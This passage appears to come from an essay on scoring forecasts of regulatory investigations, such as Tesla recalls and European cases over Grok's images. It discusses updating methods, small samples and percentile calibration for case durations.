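Updating with all the earlier cases did slightly worse than never updating. Six recalls in a row had pushed the forecast up to 67% by the time the two most recent Tesla cases closed without one. Updating separately for each of the two kinds of system did best, but the test favored that method, because that split became obvious only after the results were in. A fair test would apply the separate rates to cases that are open now, such as the investigations of Ford and of Waymo's collision with a child.

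Nine cases are also far too few to rank the methods. If a forecaster gives 20 separate events a 30% chance, six should happen on average, but anything from four to eight would be normal. Related cases provide even less information. For example, a single correct judgment could lead a forecaster to get all four European and British cases on Grok's images right.

Duration forecasts need a different kind of score. Theising and colleagues checked where each result fell within the range they had forecast. If the forecasts are good, a tenth of the results should fall in the lowest tenth of the range, a tenth in the next, and so on. For investigations, the forecaster would record the percentile at which each case closed. Open cases have to stay in the count with the percentile they have reached so far. Leaving them out would make a forecaster who expected long investigations look too pessimistic,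 because the long ones would still be open.
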